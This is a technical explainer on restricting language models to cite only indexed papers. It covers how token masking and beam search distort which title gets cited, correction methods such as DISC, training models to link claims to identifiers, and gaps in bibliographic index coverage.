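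Hosted services offer a limited alternative called structured outputs. The developer describes a format, which can include a field whose value must come from a fixed list, and the provider's software enforces it. The lists have to be short. Xu and Bouyarmane, citing documentation they consulted in February and March 2026, report a limit of 1,000 values for OpenAI and failures at about 120 for Google's Gemini. For Anthropic, they cite a 180-second limit on preparing the format and infer that it allows a few hundred values. The providers may have changed these limits since then.

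A thousand values are far too few for a bibliographic index but enough for a page of search results. A developer could search first, then restrict the citation field to the identifiers of 100 results, plus "none" for claims that no result supports. That list would fit within all three reported limits. The model would write its prose in a separate, unrestricted field.

The same combination suits open-weight models, since software can build a tree of 100 strings in a few milliseconds using almost no memory. With a tree of the whole index, however, the model could also cite a paper it knows from training but the search missed.

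## How blocking tokens changes which paper is cited

Constrained decoding guarantees that the model cites an indexed title, but it changes how often the model cites each one. If the model starts writing a title that is not in the index, the tree blocks the rest, and the model can end up citing an unrelated paper whose title starts with the same word.

### An irrelevant paper that becomes the favourite

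In this example, which uses invented titles and probabilities, a model is choosing a paper to cite for a sentence about software that suggests references. It gives "Deep" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of the title and "Neural" 0.4. Two titles start with each word, and only one of each pair is in the index.

| Title | In the index | Model's own probability | Share among indexed titles | Share with blocking |
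|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Reference Finder | No | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | – | – |
| Deep Sea Sediments | Yes | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| Neural Citation Recommendation | Yes | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 86% | 40% |
| Neural Reference Search | No | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | – | – |

The model prefers "Neural Citation Recommendation" to "Deep Sea Sediments" by six to one. One way to keep that preference is *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes titles freely and software discards them until one is in the index. This would produce the sediments paper 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36) = 14% of the time. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the general goal, which is that the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs should stay as it was in the model. If S is the set of indexed titles, the target for each title a in S is

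P_S(a) = P(a) / P(S)

Blocking tokens one step at a time, or *masking*, misses this target. Both first words can lead to an indexed title, so masking blocks neither, and the model writes "Deep" 60% of the time. The tree then allows only "Sea", and rescaling raises its probability from 0.1 to 1. The model therefore cites the sediments paper 60% of the time, or every time if the software always picks the most probable token.

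The size of the distortion depends on how much probability the tree leaves at each step. Let x(a) be the product of these amounts along the path to title a. Masking then produces the title with probability

P_mask(a) = P(a) / x(a)

Masking makes the sediments paper, for which x is 0.1, ten times as likely, but makes the other paper, for which x is 0.9, only 1.1 times as likely. The titles that gain most are those where the model had put the most probability on blocked tokens.

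Masking can also introduce a bias that the model didn't have. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that gives equal probability to all 32 strings of five binary digits, 17 of which are valid. Each valid string should appear 1/17 of the time, but masking produces 00000 half the time. This must be the only valid string that starts with 0, so it receives all the probability of that first digit, while the other 16 share the rest. In an index, a title with an unusual first word could be cited too often for the same reason.

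Beam search can avoid the error in the first example, but only if the software does not rescale the probabilities. With two beams, the system keeps both "Deep" and "Neural" and compares the complete titles. With rescaling, the titles score 0.6 and 0.4, so the system cites the sediments paper. Without rescaling, they score 0.06 and 0.36, so it cites the relevant paper. This may be why De Cao and colleagues got better results from GENRE when they left the probabilities unscaled.

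### The worst case

Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, prove how large the distortion can be. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if masking preserves the model's preferences and grows as it departs from them:

D = Σ P_S(a) · ln [ P_S(a) / P_mask(a) ]

Let p be the probability that a model produces a title outside the index when no tokens are blocked. By the theorem, for any p there is a model and an index for which D is at least of order ln(1/(1 − p)).

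The proof constructs such a case from four two-word titles. Two indexed titles share a first word, and the model gives them a total probability of 1 − p. The other two titles, one indexed and one unindexed, share a different first word. The model gives almost all of the remaining p to the unindexed title and almost none to the indexed one, yet masking produces the indexed one with probability p. If p is 0.9, then 90% of the time the system cites a paper to which the model gave almost no probability, and D is close to ln 10, or 2.3.

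Ye and colleagues conclude that "the bias is universal, regardless of language models and tasks", but the theorem proves only that a bad case exists for every p. In the example with the sediments paper, p is 0.58 and D is 0.45, about half of ln(1/0.42) = 0.87. If the unindexed titles had taken half the probability after "Deep" and half the probability after "Neural", p would have been 0.5 and D zero, because x would have been the same for both indexed titles.

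D is at most ln(1/(1 − p)), because the formulas above give P_S(a) / P_mask(a) = x(a) / (1 − p), and x(a) is at most 1. Distortion is therefore small for a model that would rarely write unindexed titles without blocking, whatever the index contains.

### Drawing again to correct the odds

To remove the distortion, Ye and colleagues propose a method called DISC. Software first draws a title by masking and calculates x for it. It accepts the title with probability x and otherwise draws again. In the example, this gives

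- Deep Sea Sediments: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- Neural Citation Recommendation: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

These are the model's own probabilities, so the sediments paper makes up 14% of the accepted titles, as it should.

On average, the software needs 1/(1 − p) draws to accept a title, or 2.4 in the example, the same as plain rejection sampling. If the model gives indexed titles a total probability of 1%, both methods need about 100 draws. For this reason, Dang, Song and colleagues rule out rejection sampling for complex restrictions in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026). Needing many draws could also be a problem for citations, since Zhao, Tang and Qian could confirm fewer than half of the references that models wrote from memory.

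The advantage of DISC is that every draw is an indexed title, so the software can stop early and still have something to cite. After rejecting K titles, it draws K more and picks one of those at random, with chances proportional to x. In the example with K = 4, the software reaches this point 11% of the time, and the sediments paper receives 16% of all citations, close to the target of 14%.

Ye and colleagues tested DISC on finding Wikipedia articles, not on scholarly citations. The first three rows of the table use versions of the model behind GENRE. The last two use Llama 3.2 3B, which had three examples in its prompt and no extra training. All scores are out of 1, and higher is better.

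| Task | No restriction | Prefix tree | DISC, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching names to articles, first model | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| Matching names to articles, second model | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.789 |
| Finding relevant articles | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Finding entries for short queries | 0.340 | 0.600 | 0.735 |
| Finding articles about climate claims | 0.160 | 0.271 | 0.295 |

The largest gain over the tree, 0.135 for short queries, is probably not all due to the correction. Ye and colleagues say that DISC should match the tree when K = 1, but at that setting DISC scored 0.640 on this task and the tree scored 0.600. Other differences between the programs, or chance, may explain the 0.04 difference. The published procedure would reduce the share of the sediments paper from 60% to 41% even when K = 1, so the tested software may also have differed from that procedure.

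The gains may also be smaller in systems that use beam search. The scores above come from drawing one token at a time at random. For the second name-matching model, adding a second beam raised the score with K = 1 from 0.776 to 0.807, higher than DISC's score without beams at K = 4. With two beams, raising K from 1 to 2 added only 0.002.

DISC was sometimes faster than the tree because it works entirely on the graphics processor. It stores all the titles in one sorted list and checks only the model's 50 most probable tokens at each step, which worked about as well as checking 1,000. The software adds each token to the text so far and looks up the result by binary search, which takes about 23 comparisons for six million titles. But if none of the 50 tokens continues an indexed title, the software has no token to write, which might happen more often with obscure papers than with Wikipedia articles.

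With K = 1, DISC took 20 seconds for all the short queries, compared with 172 for the tree. With K = 4, DISC took 77 seconds for the short queries and 305 for the climate claims, which the tree finished in 235. DISC's running time grew almost in proportion to K, so accepting titles early saved little time in these tests.

The tree in this comparison ran on the main processor, but newer trees can be searched on the accelerator, as in STATIC and *FlashTrie* (Anandakumar, Mukkara and colleagues, 2026). *FlashTrie* takes less than 3 milliseconds with 800 million search keywords and up to 1,000 beams. DISC's correction of the odds is therefore a better reason to use it today than its speed.

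### Taking later tokens into account

A system could also correct the odds while the model is writing. At each step, it would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to produce an indexed title if no tokens were blocked. That chance is 0.1 after "Deep" and 0.9 after "Neural", so the first step would have the right odds of 0.06 to 0.36. But *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that nobody can calculate this chance exactly in general, because it depends on every possible continuation.

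*Sequential Monte Carlo* approximates it by writing many outputs at once. Suppose the software starts ten titles, six beginning with "Deep" and four with "Neural". After the second word, each "Deep" title gets a weight of 0.1 and each "Neural" title a weight of 0.9. The totals are 0.6 and 3.6, so the sediments paper's share is again 14%. The software then draws ten titles from this group in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, and continues writing them.

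The method applies the weights only after the model has made a bad start, so it may need many parallel outputs. Dang and colleagues reduce the number by training a small statistical model to imitate the language model and estimate which tokens are likely to lead to a valid ending. They tested this on function calls, database queries and sentences that had to contain certain keywords, but not on a large set of titles.

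For a short list, P(a) is easy to calculate exactly. If a search has returned 100 papers, the model can score each complete title without masking. Long titles tend to get lower scores because their scores are products of more probabilities, so the developer may need to adjust for length. Alternatively, the developer can give each paper a key that is a single token. The tree then blocks tokens at only one step, so x is the same for every paper and masking causes no distortion.

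### Finding the best paper but missing the others

Masking can cause errors even if the model's relevance estimates are perfect. To show this, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, imagine a model that assigns every possible document its exact relevance to a query. A document can be any string of m tokens from a vocabulary of k tokens, and the index is a random sample of these strings, each included with probability q.

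When this model chooses its first token, it adds up the relevance of all possible documents that start with it. It should count only the ones in the index. For a large vocabulary, Wu and colleagues show that the resulting error in the first token, measured by the same divergence as above, is at least about

0.05 · A / q

A measures how concentrated relevance is among documents with the same first token. It is close to 1 if one document has almost all the relevance, and small if many documents share it equally. When all possible documents are equally relevant and k is 1,000, the bound is 0.05 for an index of 1,000 documents but only 0.00005 for an index of a million. When many documents share each first token, the random gaps in the index mostly average out.

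In simulations with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the error was around 0.19 when relevance was spread evenly and around 6 when it was highly concentrated. Citations are probably closer to the concentrated case, because most claims have only a few suitable sources. The errors average out over many random indexes, but a real system has only one. A model trained on that index could learn which titles it contains, which would remove this error.

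Beam search causes a separate problem, which Wu and colleagues analyse without any blocking. It ranks each partial title by the total probability of everything that could follow, so many mediocre papers can outweigh one good paper. In this invented example, all the papers are in the index:

| First word | Papers that start with it | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 60 loosely related papers, 0.006 each | 0.36 |
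| Citation | One relevant paper | 0.30 |
| Neural | One relevant paper | 0.20 |
| Other words | Various | Less than 0.20 each |

With two beams, the system keeps "Learning" and "Citation". It correctly ranks the "Citation" paper first but puts one of the loosely related papers second. The "Neural" paper should have come second, but the system dropped it at the first word and cannot recover it later. Recall@2 is therefore 0.5.

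Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They scatter a small number of relevant documents at random among the branches of the tree. Each relevant document scores far higher than any irrelevant one, but only about as much as the total score of the irrelevant documents varies from branch to branch. Let λ be the number of relevant documents divided by the number of branches. If the system keeps as many branches as there are relevant documents, then with high probability the top branch contains a relevant document, but the share of relevant branches that it keeps is at most

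0.5 + max(0.65 − 0.15/λ, 0)

For λ below about 0.23, this is one half. The simulation by Wu and colleagues had about 34 million documents in each branch. A relevant document scored around 5,400 and an irrelevant one at most about 2.7, but the system still lost about half of the relevant branches. They acknowledge that the result depends on this choice of scores. When they increased the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, recall soon became perfect.

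They also tested the first step on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, using an existing search model's scores to stand in for the perfect model. For each query, they counted the 50 highest-scoring passages as relevant. Each passage's identifier began with one of 256 codes, and the system kept the 50 most probable first codes. These included 53.7% to 67.5% of the first codes that led to a relevant passage, depending on the query set. The most probable code led to a relevant passage for 69.8% to 90.5% of queries.

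These results suggest that beam search is better at finding one good citation than a complete list. However, the test covers only the first code and uses web passages instead of papers. The codes also come from a system trained on this collection. Titles might do worse, because papers on the same subject often start with different words.

More beams would help but would require more computation. Three would have been enough to keep the "Neural" paper in the example. *GRAFT* (2026) describes a system for exploring scientific literature that uses 50 beams. It ranks complete identifiers by their average log-probability per token, so that long ones are not penalized just for their length. *WIDE* (2026), which concerns searches between media types such as text and images, instead has the model write a wildcard when its prediction of the next token is uncertain. Software then compares all the candidates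 that fit, so an early guess does not eliminate a relevant one.

### Drafting freely before applying the restriction

Another way to reduce the distortion is to lower the probability the model gives to blocked tokens. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) have the model write an unrestricted draft, then add that draft to the prompt and have the model write its final answer with the restriction on. Since the draft contains the intended answer, the model should give more probability to the allowed tokens that express it.

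Reddy and colleagues tested this on mathematics and logic problems, mostly with answers in JSON, a standard data format. Across six models and four sets of problems, average accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5% with a draft. The table shows results for one set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Draft alone | Masking alone | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
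| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The masking itself seems to cause most of the loss. When Reddy and colleagues described the format in the prompt but did not enforce it, the 14B model still got 70.8% right. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo also found that restrictions frequently reduced the performance of models trained to follow instructions, though models with only pretraining often improved.

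The extra step added 13% to the total running time for the 7B model and 36% for the 1B model. Part of the accuracy gain comes from letting the model write more. When both methods had the same number of tokens, the gain was only 3.4 percentage points for a 1.5B model but still 9.4 points for the 1B model.

Reddy and colleagues did not test citations, and their results may not carry over. Their format restricts how the model writes an answer but rarely which answer it can give, so the model can almost always turn a correct draft into a correct final answer. An index does restrict which answer the model can give, because the model cannot cite a paper named in its draft if that paper is not in the index.

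In the example above, a draft could make the mistaken citation of the sediments paper less or more likely. If the draft describes the needed paper as one about recommending citations, the probability of "Deep" might fall from 0.6 to 0.1, and the model would then cite the sediments paper only 10% of the time. But if the draft names "Deep Reference Finder", which is not in the index, the probability of "Deep" might rise to 0.95, and the tree would then force the model to cite the sediments paper 95% of the time.

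*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) gives a real example of this kind of substitution. A model writing a program tried to call a function it had not yet defined. The restriction blocked the new name, so the model had to call an existing function instead.

The second step also rarely corrects a bad draft. In tests of four models, a wrong draft led to a correct final answer at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 73% to 84% for a correct draft. For citations, it therefore seems safer to have the model describe the paper it needs without naming one. RICHES does something similar with its keywords.

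A system could leave a claim uncited when x is low, since the unrestricted model would probably have written a title that the index lacks. In the mathematics tests, the sum of the logarithms of these retained probabilities correlated at 0.71 with whether the final answer was correct. This is only indirect evidence that the approach would work for citations, and a strict threshold would also reject some correct papers whose titles the model gets slightly wrong.

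## Training a model to connect claims with identifiers

A tree of titles limits what a model can cite, but the model still chooses among the permitted titles by its own probabilities. Even without the distortion that masking causes, it picks the right title only if it already gave that title a higher probability than the other indexed titles. A model that has not learned which title belongs to which content would do so only by chance. If it chose at random from 20,000 titles, it would be right about once in 20,000 citations, and every wrong citation would name a real paper.

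In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on papers with their titles attached and then let it cite only titles from the collection. On scientific questions, 2.4% of its citations named the right paper, compared with 32.6% after a different kind of training on the same papers.

### Learning from the citations in other papers

Galactica, a language model for science from Meta, was an early attempt to teach a model to connect claims with identifiers. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained it on a collection that included about 48 million papers, in which they replaced each citation with an opening marker, the cited work's title and first author, and a closing marker. For example, the words "long short-term memory" come just before "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between the markers. To get a citation, a user ends the prompt with the opening marker, and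 the model writes a title.

The researchers also tried identifying papers by codes made of letters and digits. Titles gave more accurate citations, but small models were more likely to invent titles than codes. Galactica did not use a tree of valid titles to prevent this.

The model was tested on 1,869 passages from arXiv papers, each cut off just before a citation. The smallest version, with 125 million parameters, named the right paper 7.1% of the time, and the largest, with 120 billion, 36.6%. A keyword search found the right paper 5.3% of the time, and an embedding search trained on 10 million citations 8.2%. Better search models, such as ScholarCopilot's, may have since closed this gap.

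Galactica learns when to cite a paper mainly from the sentences that cite it, so it has few examples to learn from when a paper is rarely cited. The smaller versions cited popular papers too often, but this bias decreased with model size.

### Attaching identifiers to the documents themselves

A developer can instead attach each identifier to the document's own text, which also works for documents that nobody has cited. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this with 100,000 short documents, each listing facts about two to four invented people. Each identifier combined the first three letters of those people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents and then on questions and cited answers about half of them. They tested it on questions about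 the other half, using beam search restricted to existing identifiers.

When the identifier appeared once, at the start or end of each training document, the model rarely cited the right document, but when it appeared after every sentence, 47.3% of the correct answers came with the right identifier. This is probably because a model trained with the identifier at the end learns to write it after seeing the whole document, whereas a question and its answer contain only one fact from that document.

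Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. An alternative method put the identifier only at the end of the document and had the model recite the rest before citing it. This also worked reasonably well but would be impractical for a full-length paper.

Training also required extra copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. Copying the facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. Documents with more facts were harder to cite, which suggests that scholarly papers may be difficult to cite because they contain many facts.

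### Passive and active indexing

Huang and colleagues moved from invented biographies to longer and more varied documents. They took Qwen-2.5-7B, trained it further on about 390 million tokens of text, and then taught it to answer questions with citations. Each document's title was its identifier. If two documents shared a title, a language model renamed one of them. The researchers tested the result on four sets of questions:

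| Question set | Documents to cite | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Wikipedia articles | Several facts |
| ELI5 | Web pages | An explanation with several facts |
| SciQAG | 22,743 arXiv papers | One fact |
| RepliQA | 7,182 invented documents | One fact |

For ASQA and ELI5, GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, and another model checked whether the cited documents supported them. For SciQAG and RepliQA, a citation counted as correct only if it named the document the question came from. The researchers scored the answers separately from the citations.

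*Passive indexing* adds the title to the end of each 768-token piece of a document. This trains the model to predict

P(title | text of the document)

but when it cites, it needs to predict

P(title | question and answer)

The answer is usually a short paraphrase, so it may share few words with the text that came before the title in training.

*Active indexing* adds synthetic questions and answers that give the model practice in using the titles. It works in two directions:

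- In forward training, the model practises recalling facts from a title. A language model picks up to ten names or concepts from a document and writes questions that mention them and the title, along with detailed answers.
- In backward training, the model practises recalling a title from a fact. Software collects passages from two to four related documents, and a language model writes a question that requires several of them. The answer gives a title after each claim.

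The synthetic text came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original collection. Training took 320 hours of processor time on H200 chips, compared with 43 for passive indexing.

The table shows citation precision for Qwen-2.5-7B, in per cent.

| Training | ASQA | ELI5 | SciQAG | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the documents | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
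| Active, forward only | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Active, backward only | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Active, both directions | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

On the scientific questions, active indexing barely changed the quality of the answers, which scored 65.7 with passive indexing and 66.6 with active indexing. The passively trained model answered about as well but could not name the paper that contained the answer. Backward training helped more than forward training, which is unsurprising because it resembles the task of citing.

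Before any training on the documents, the model did much better on Wikipedia questions than on scientific ones, probably because a Wikipedia article's title is usually the name of its subject, while a scientific paper's title is much harder to guess from a fact in it. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93.0 for its answers to the scientific questions and 0.0 for its citations, but the researchers could not restrict it to the collection's titles because it is a hosted model.

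The scores for SciQAG and RepliQA may be too low because documents other than the expected one can also support an answer. In GPT-4.1's check of the RepliQA citations, 7% of answers cited such a document. The share could be higher for real papers, which often report the same fact. But an undercount of this size could not explain a 30-point difference between the two kinds of training.

Even with active indexing, about two thirds of the citations for scientific questions did not match the expected paper. Larger or different models did only somewhat better, with match rates of 34.8% for Qwen-2.5-14B and 39.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The synthetic text may also teach models poor citation practices. In one published example, an answer about the plastic polypropylene cites a study of a different polymer, with the explanation that "similar principles apply".

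### From recognising a document to citing it

Memorising which title belongs to which document was much easier than using that knowledge in an answer. Huang and colleagues measured this on RepliQA by giving the model less and less of the original document. The table shows how often the model ranked the right title first.

| What the model receives | Passive indexing | Passive, with more repetition | Active indexing |
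|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| The question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| The question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

With active indexing, accuracy fell from 95.2% for the full document to 54.2% for the model's own answer. Some of the last drop, from 66.4%, probably comes from wrong answers, which may point to the wrong document. More repetition helped the passively trained model recognise full documents but made it slightly worse at citing them. A high score for recognising documents is therefore poor evidence that a model can cite them. (These models trained only on RepliQA, which may be why 54.2% is so much higher than the 24.4% in the previous table.)

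When the actively trained model ranked titles for its own answer, the right title was among its top ten 88.4% of the time. A system could therefore use the model to suggest ten documents, retrieve their text, and choose one that supports the claim.

The model might also be guessing from the wording of the titles, so the researchers ranked all 6,822 RepliQA titles by similarity to each question and answer. The right title ranked 208th on average, so picking the closest title would usually fail. The model's precision was 55.9% when the right title ranked near the top and about 40% when it ranked far down, which suggests that the model uses the wording but also remembers which document contains the fact.

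The wording can also lead the model to cite the wrong document. When asked how Boston was improving digital access, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" instead of the expected "Boston's Infrastructure Development Initiatives: Paving the Way Forward". The tree could not prevent this error because it permits both titles.

### Memory compared with retrieval

Huang and colleagues also compared citing from memory with giving the model five retrieved documents. They varied search quality by mixing results from an embedding search, which worked well on RepliQA, with results from a keyword search, which did not. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

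| System | Mostly poor search results | Good search results |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only, with active indexing | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Retrieved documents only | 19.8 | 62.2 |
| Retrieved documents, with memory as a fallback | 32.9 | 62.5 |
| Trained to combine both | 36.1 | 59.2 |

Good retrieval almost doubled the score, and adding memory to it made almost no difference. Memory helped when the search returned mostly irrelevant documents. The researchers describe the same overall pattern for citation quality, where retrieval works better when the search is good and memory works better when it is poor.

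The main advantage of memory is that it uses far less input text per question, since retrieval required about 130 times as much. For a system that already has good search, these results give little reason to train the model on the whole index.

### Papers that the tree permits but the model never learns

A model trained on a collection will not necessarily be trained to cite every paper in it. *GRAFT*, published in August 2026, describes an example. Its system takes a whole paper and suggests related ones from a collection of 11,359 papers on language processing, rather than finding a source for a claim.

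A language model first summarises each paper in short statements about its problems, methods, results and contributions. It writes about four of each kind, and the first 12 tokens of each statement become an identifier. One paper has the identifier "lack of systematic, comparable evaluation of post-hoc explainability". Each paper has about 16 identifiers, so the model can find it in several ways.

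Next, software links each paper to the 20 others most similar to it in each of the four respects, based on the statements and on shared citations. The researchers used these links to train Llama 3.2 1B to read a statement from one paper and write an identifier of a linked paper. Prefix trees restrict its output to existing identifiers.

Because links run in one direction, some papers' identifiers never appeared as a correct answer in training. Suppose a paper on translating a rare language links to a famous paper on machine translation. The famous paper has 20 closer neighbours, so it does not link back. If no other paper links to the rare-language paper, its identifiers are never a correct answer. This happened to 16% of the collection, or about 1,800 papers. The tree allowed the model to write their identifiers, but the model had never been trained to do so and gave them too little probability.

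Keeping more links would have reduced the problem. With 50 per paper instead of 20, only 1.5% of papers would have had no incoming link, but many of the extra links would have been weak. Training each paper on its own text, another common solution, would have taught the model to suggest the paper that the user had just entered. The researchers instead made three changes:

| Training | Recall@20 |
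|---|---|
| All links equally often | 0.296 |
| Strong links more often | 0.307 |
| Also at least three examples for each identifier that has an incoming link | 0.322 |
| Also reversed links for papers with no incoming link | 0.326 |

The last change included every paper in the training data. If the rare-language paper links to the famous one, the model now also learns to suggest the rare-language paper when given the famous one. The measured benefit was only 0.004, which could be due to chance. Recall also varied oddly with the minimum number of examples. It was 0.299 with a minimum of one, which was lower than with no minimum, and 0.294 with a minimum of four.

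The teacher scored 0.357 on the same test, so the model reached 91% of its recall. Both scores look low partly because each query has about 39 correct papers, of which a list of 20 can contain at most about half. But the test mainly measures how well the model imitates its teacher, because the "correct" papers are the query's neighbours in the teacher's network. The system also uses the network's links to rerank the model's suggestions and discard those without a link. Without this step, a nearly identical version scored 0.284, slightly below the 0.295 of an ordinary embedding search on titles and abstracts.

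### Queries from papers outside the collection

A second test is more convincing because it uses real citations. The researchers took 500 papers from outside the collection and checked whether *GRAFT* could find the papers in the collection that they cite, an average of about four each. The 500 papers had no links in the network, so the system favoured suggestions closely linked to one another.

| Method | Recall@5 | Recall@20 |
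|---|---|---|
| *GRAFT* | 0.367 | 0.548 |
| Teacher network | 0.218 | 0.501 |
| Keyword search | 0.164 | 0.309 |
| Embedding search | 0.152 | 0.293 |

Here the model did better than its teacher, especially in the first five results. Of its correct suggestions, 47.4% were not among the 50 papers most similar to the query, so it had learned more than which papers use similar language. Llama's original training may also have helped, since it could have included some of the 500 papers and their reference lists.

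Only the queries in this test were new. Every paper that the system suggested was one of the 11,359 in the collection.

### Titles, keywords or numbers

Three of these studies compared different kinds of identifiers, and ordinary language did best in all of them.

| Study and measure | Text | Keywords | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues: right document cited, among correct answers | 47.3% (parts of surnames) | not tested | 39.8% (random) |
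| Huang and colleagues: right identifier chosen for a full paper | 53.3% (titles) | 32.0% (topics) | 2.0% (cluster codes) |
| *GRAFT*: recall@20 | 0.296 (statements) | 0.260 (clusters) | 0.121 (cluster codes) |

Software makes cluster codes by sorting similar papers into groups, dividing each group into smaller ones, and giving each paper one number per level. Related papers therefore have similar codes, but the model must learn each code from scratch during training. Keywords use familiar words, but they describe a group of papers, so papers in the same group can get the same identifier. A title or statement describes one paper in words that the model already associates with the paper's subject.

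These tests used models of about one billion parameters and at most 100,000 documents. Huang and colleagues suggest that short codes might do better in a much larger collection, where memorising every title would take up more of the model's capacity. That could matter for a system like STATIC, which runs fastest with short codes.

Galactica's small models invented titles more often than codes, but a prefix tree removes that disadvantage.

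### Adding new papers

Software can add a new title to a prefix tree almost immediately, but this allows the model to cite a paper it has learned nothing about. The same problem affected the 16% that *GRAFT* initially failed to teach. GENRE could often copy a new article's title from the passage, but scholarly claims rarely include the cited paper's title.

*GRAFT* can use a new paper as a query straight away, but developers must retrain it before it can suggest that paper. Active indexing also requires retraining, as well as new synthetic questions for each document. The wait for retraining comes on top of any delay before the paper appears in the index. For an embedding search, developers only need to compute and store the new paper's embedding.

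Frequent retraining can also damage the model. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on RepliQA alone and then measured its perplexity on Wikipedia. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. It rose from 6.7 to 26.5 with active indexing and to 32.2 when the training text had no titles, so the narrow range of documents seems to be the main cause. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 56.0% to 50.5%. Mixing older text into the training might reduce the damage, but each update would require more computation.

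A larger index would probably also need a larger model. An earlier version of *GRAFT* had a recall@20 of 0.322 with one billion parameters, 0.248 with 0.6 billion and 0.089 with 0.36 billion, all for only 11,359 papers. Nobody has shown how large a model must be to learn the more than 300 million works in OpenAlex's core. *GRAFT* suggests using its method for collections that grow in batches. To cite papers that appear between batches, a system has to search for them and put their text in the prompt, in which case the model doesn't need to have learned which title belongs to which content.

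## Relevant works that a restricted system cannot cite

A system that can cite only from an index cannot cite works that don't exist, but it also misses many that do. To appear in an answer, the right work must have a record in the index, the search must find that record, and the model must choose it from the results:

P(cited) = P(indexed) · P(found | indexed) · P(chosen | found)

ScholarCopilot's figures give an example. Wang and colleagues matched 87% of the references in their computer-science papers to a record in arXiv or Semantic Scholar, and their search placed the cited paper in its top ten 64.8% of the time. Those two numbers are measurements. If we assume that the model then picks the right paper from the ten 80% of the time, the product is

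0.87 × 0.648 × 0.8 = 0.45

The system would therefore cite the same work as the original authors in fewer than half of cases.

This is a rough estimate, because the factors come from different tests. The 87% refers to two databases, but ScholarCopilot searches only 670,000 arXiv papers. If the search test included cited works outside that collection, then 0.648 already includes some of the loss from missing records, and multiplying the factors counts that loss twice. The factors also vary with the kind of work. An obscure report is less likely than a famous paper to have a record, and less likely to be found if it has one.

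In this example, improving the search would help more than improving the index. A perfect index would raise the product only to 0.52, while a search that succeeded 90% of the time would raise it to 0.63. If a model cites from memory through a prefix tree, the second factor depends on its training. *GRAFT*, for example, at first never learned to suggest 16% of papers.

### How much of the literature has a record

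Wang and colleagues extracted 19 million cited titles from their training papers and matched 88% of them, 10 million to arXiv and another 6.8 million to Semantic Scholar. Most of the rest were web addresses or works in neither database. Wang and colleagues describe the 19 million titles as unique, but 500,000 papers with an average of 38 references would have 19 million references in total, so the count probably includes a work once for every paper that cites it. The share of distinct works with a record may therefore be lower than 88%.

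Only 53% of the titles matched papers on arXiv. ScholarCopilot searches only arXiv, a limit its developers chose to keep the quality of references high. With 0.53 as the first factor, the product in the example falls from 0.45 to 0.27.

Larger indexes do much better. Zhao and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the titles of 111 million references and found 95.1% of them. Many of the rest were not scholarly works or had titles that the software had extracted badly. After the researchers removed the non-scholarly works and corrected the titles, only 1.54% had no match. However, some of the works they removed, such as government reports or news articles, could be good sources that a system restricted to these indexes could not cite.

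Coverage is far worse for scholarship in some other languages. In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex for 1,987 core Chinese-language journals and found 734. OpenAlex included only 24% of the articles that the Chinese database Wanfang Data recorded for those 734 journals.

| Field | Core journals in OpenAlex | Articles in OpenAlex, from those journals only |
|---|---|---|
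| Biological sciences | 70% | 31% |
| Medicine and health | 64% | 19% |
| Industrial technology | 34% | 27% |
| Economics | 30% | 21% |
| History and geography | 24% | 9% |
| Literature | 8% | 10% |
| All fields | 37% | 24% |

If the missing journals are about as large as the others in their fields, OpenAlex has roughly a tenth of all the articles in the 1,987 journals. A system restricted to OpenAlex could then cite only about a tenth of them, even with a perfect search and a perfect model.

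This is consistent with the 95.1% figure because Zhao and colleagues counted works cited by papers in four large collections, while Zhang and colleagues counted the works that exist. Authors who write in English may seldom cite Chinese-language articles, so a restricted system would work well for them but poorly for a historian of China.

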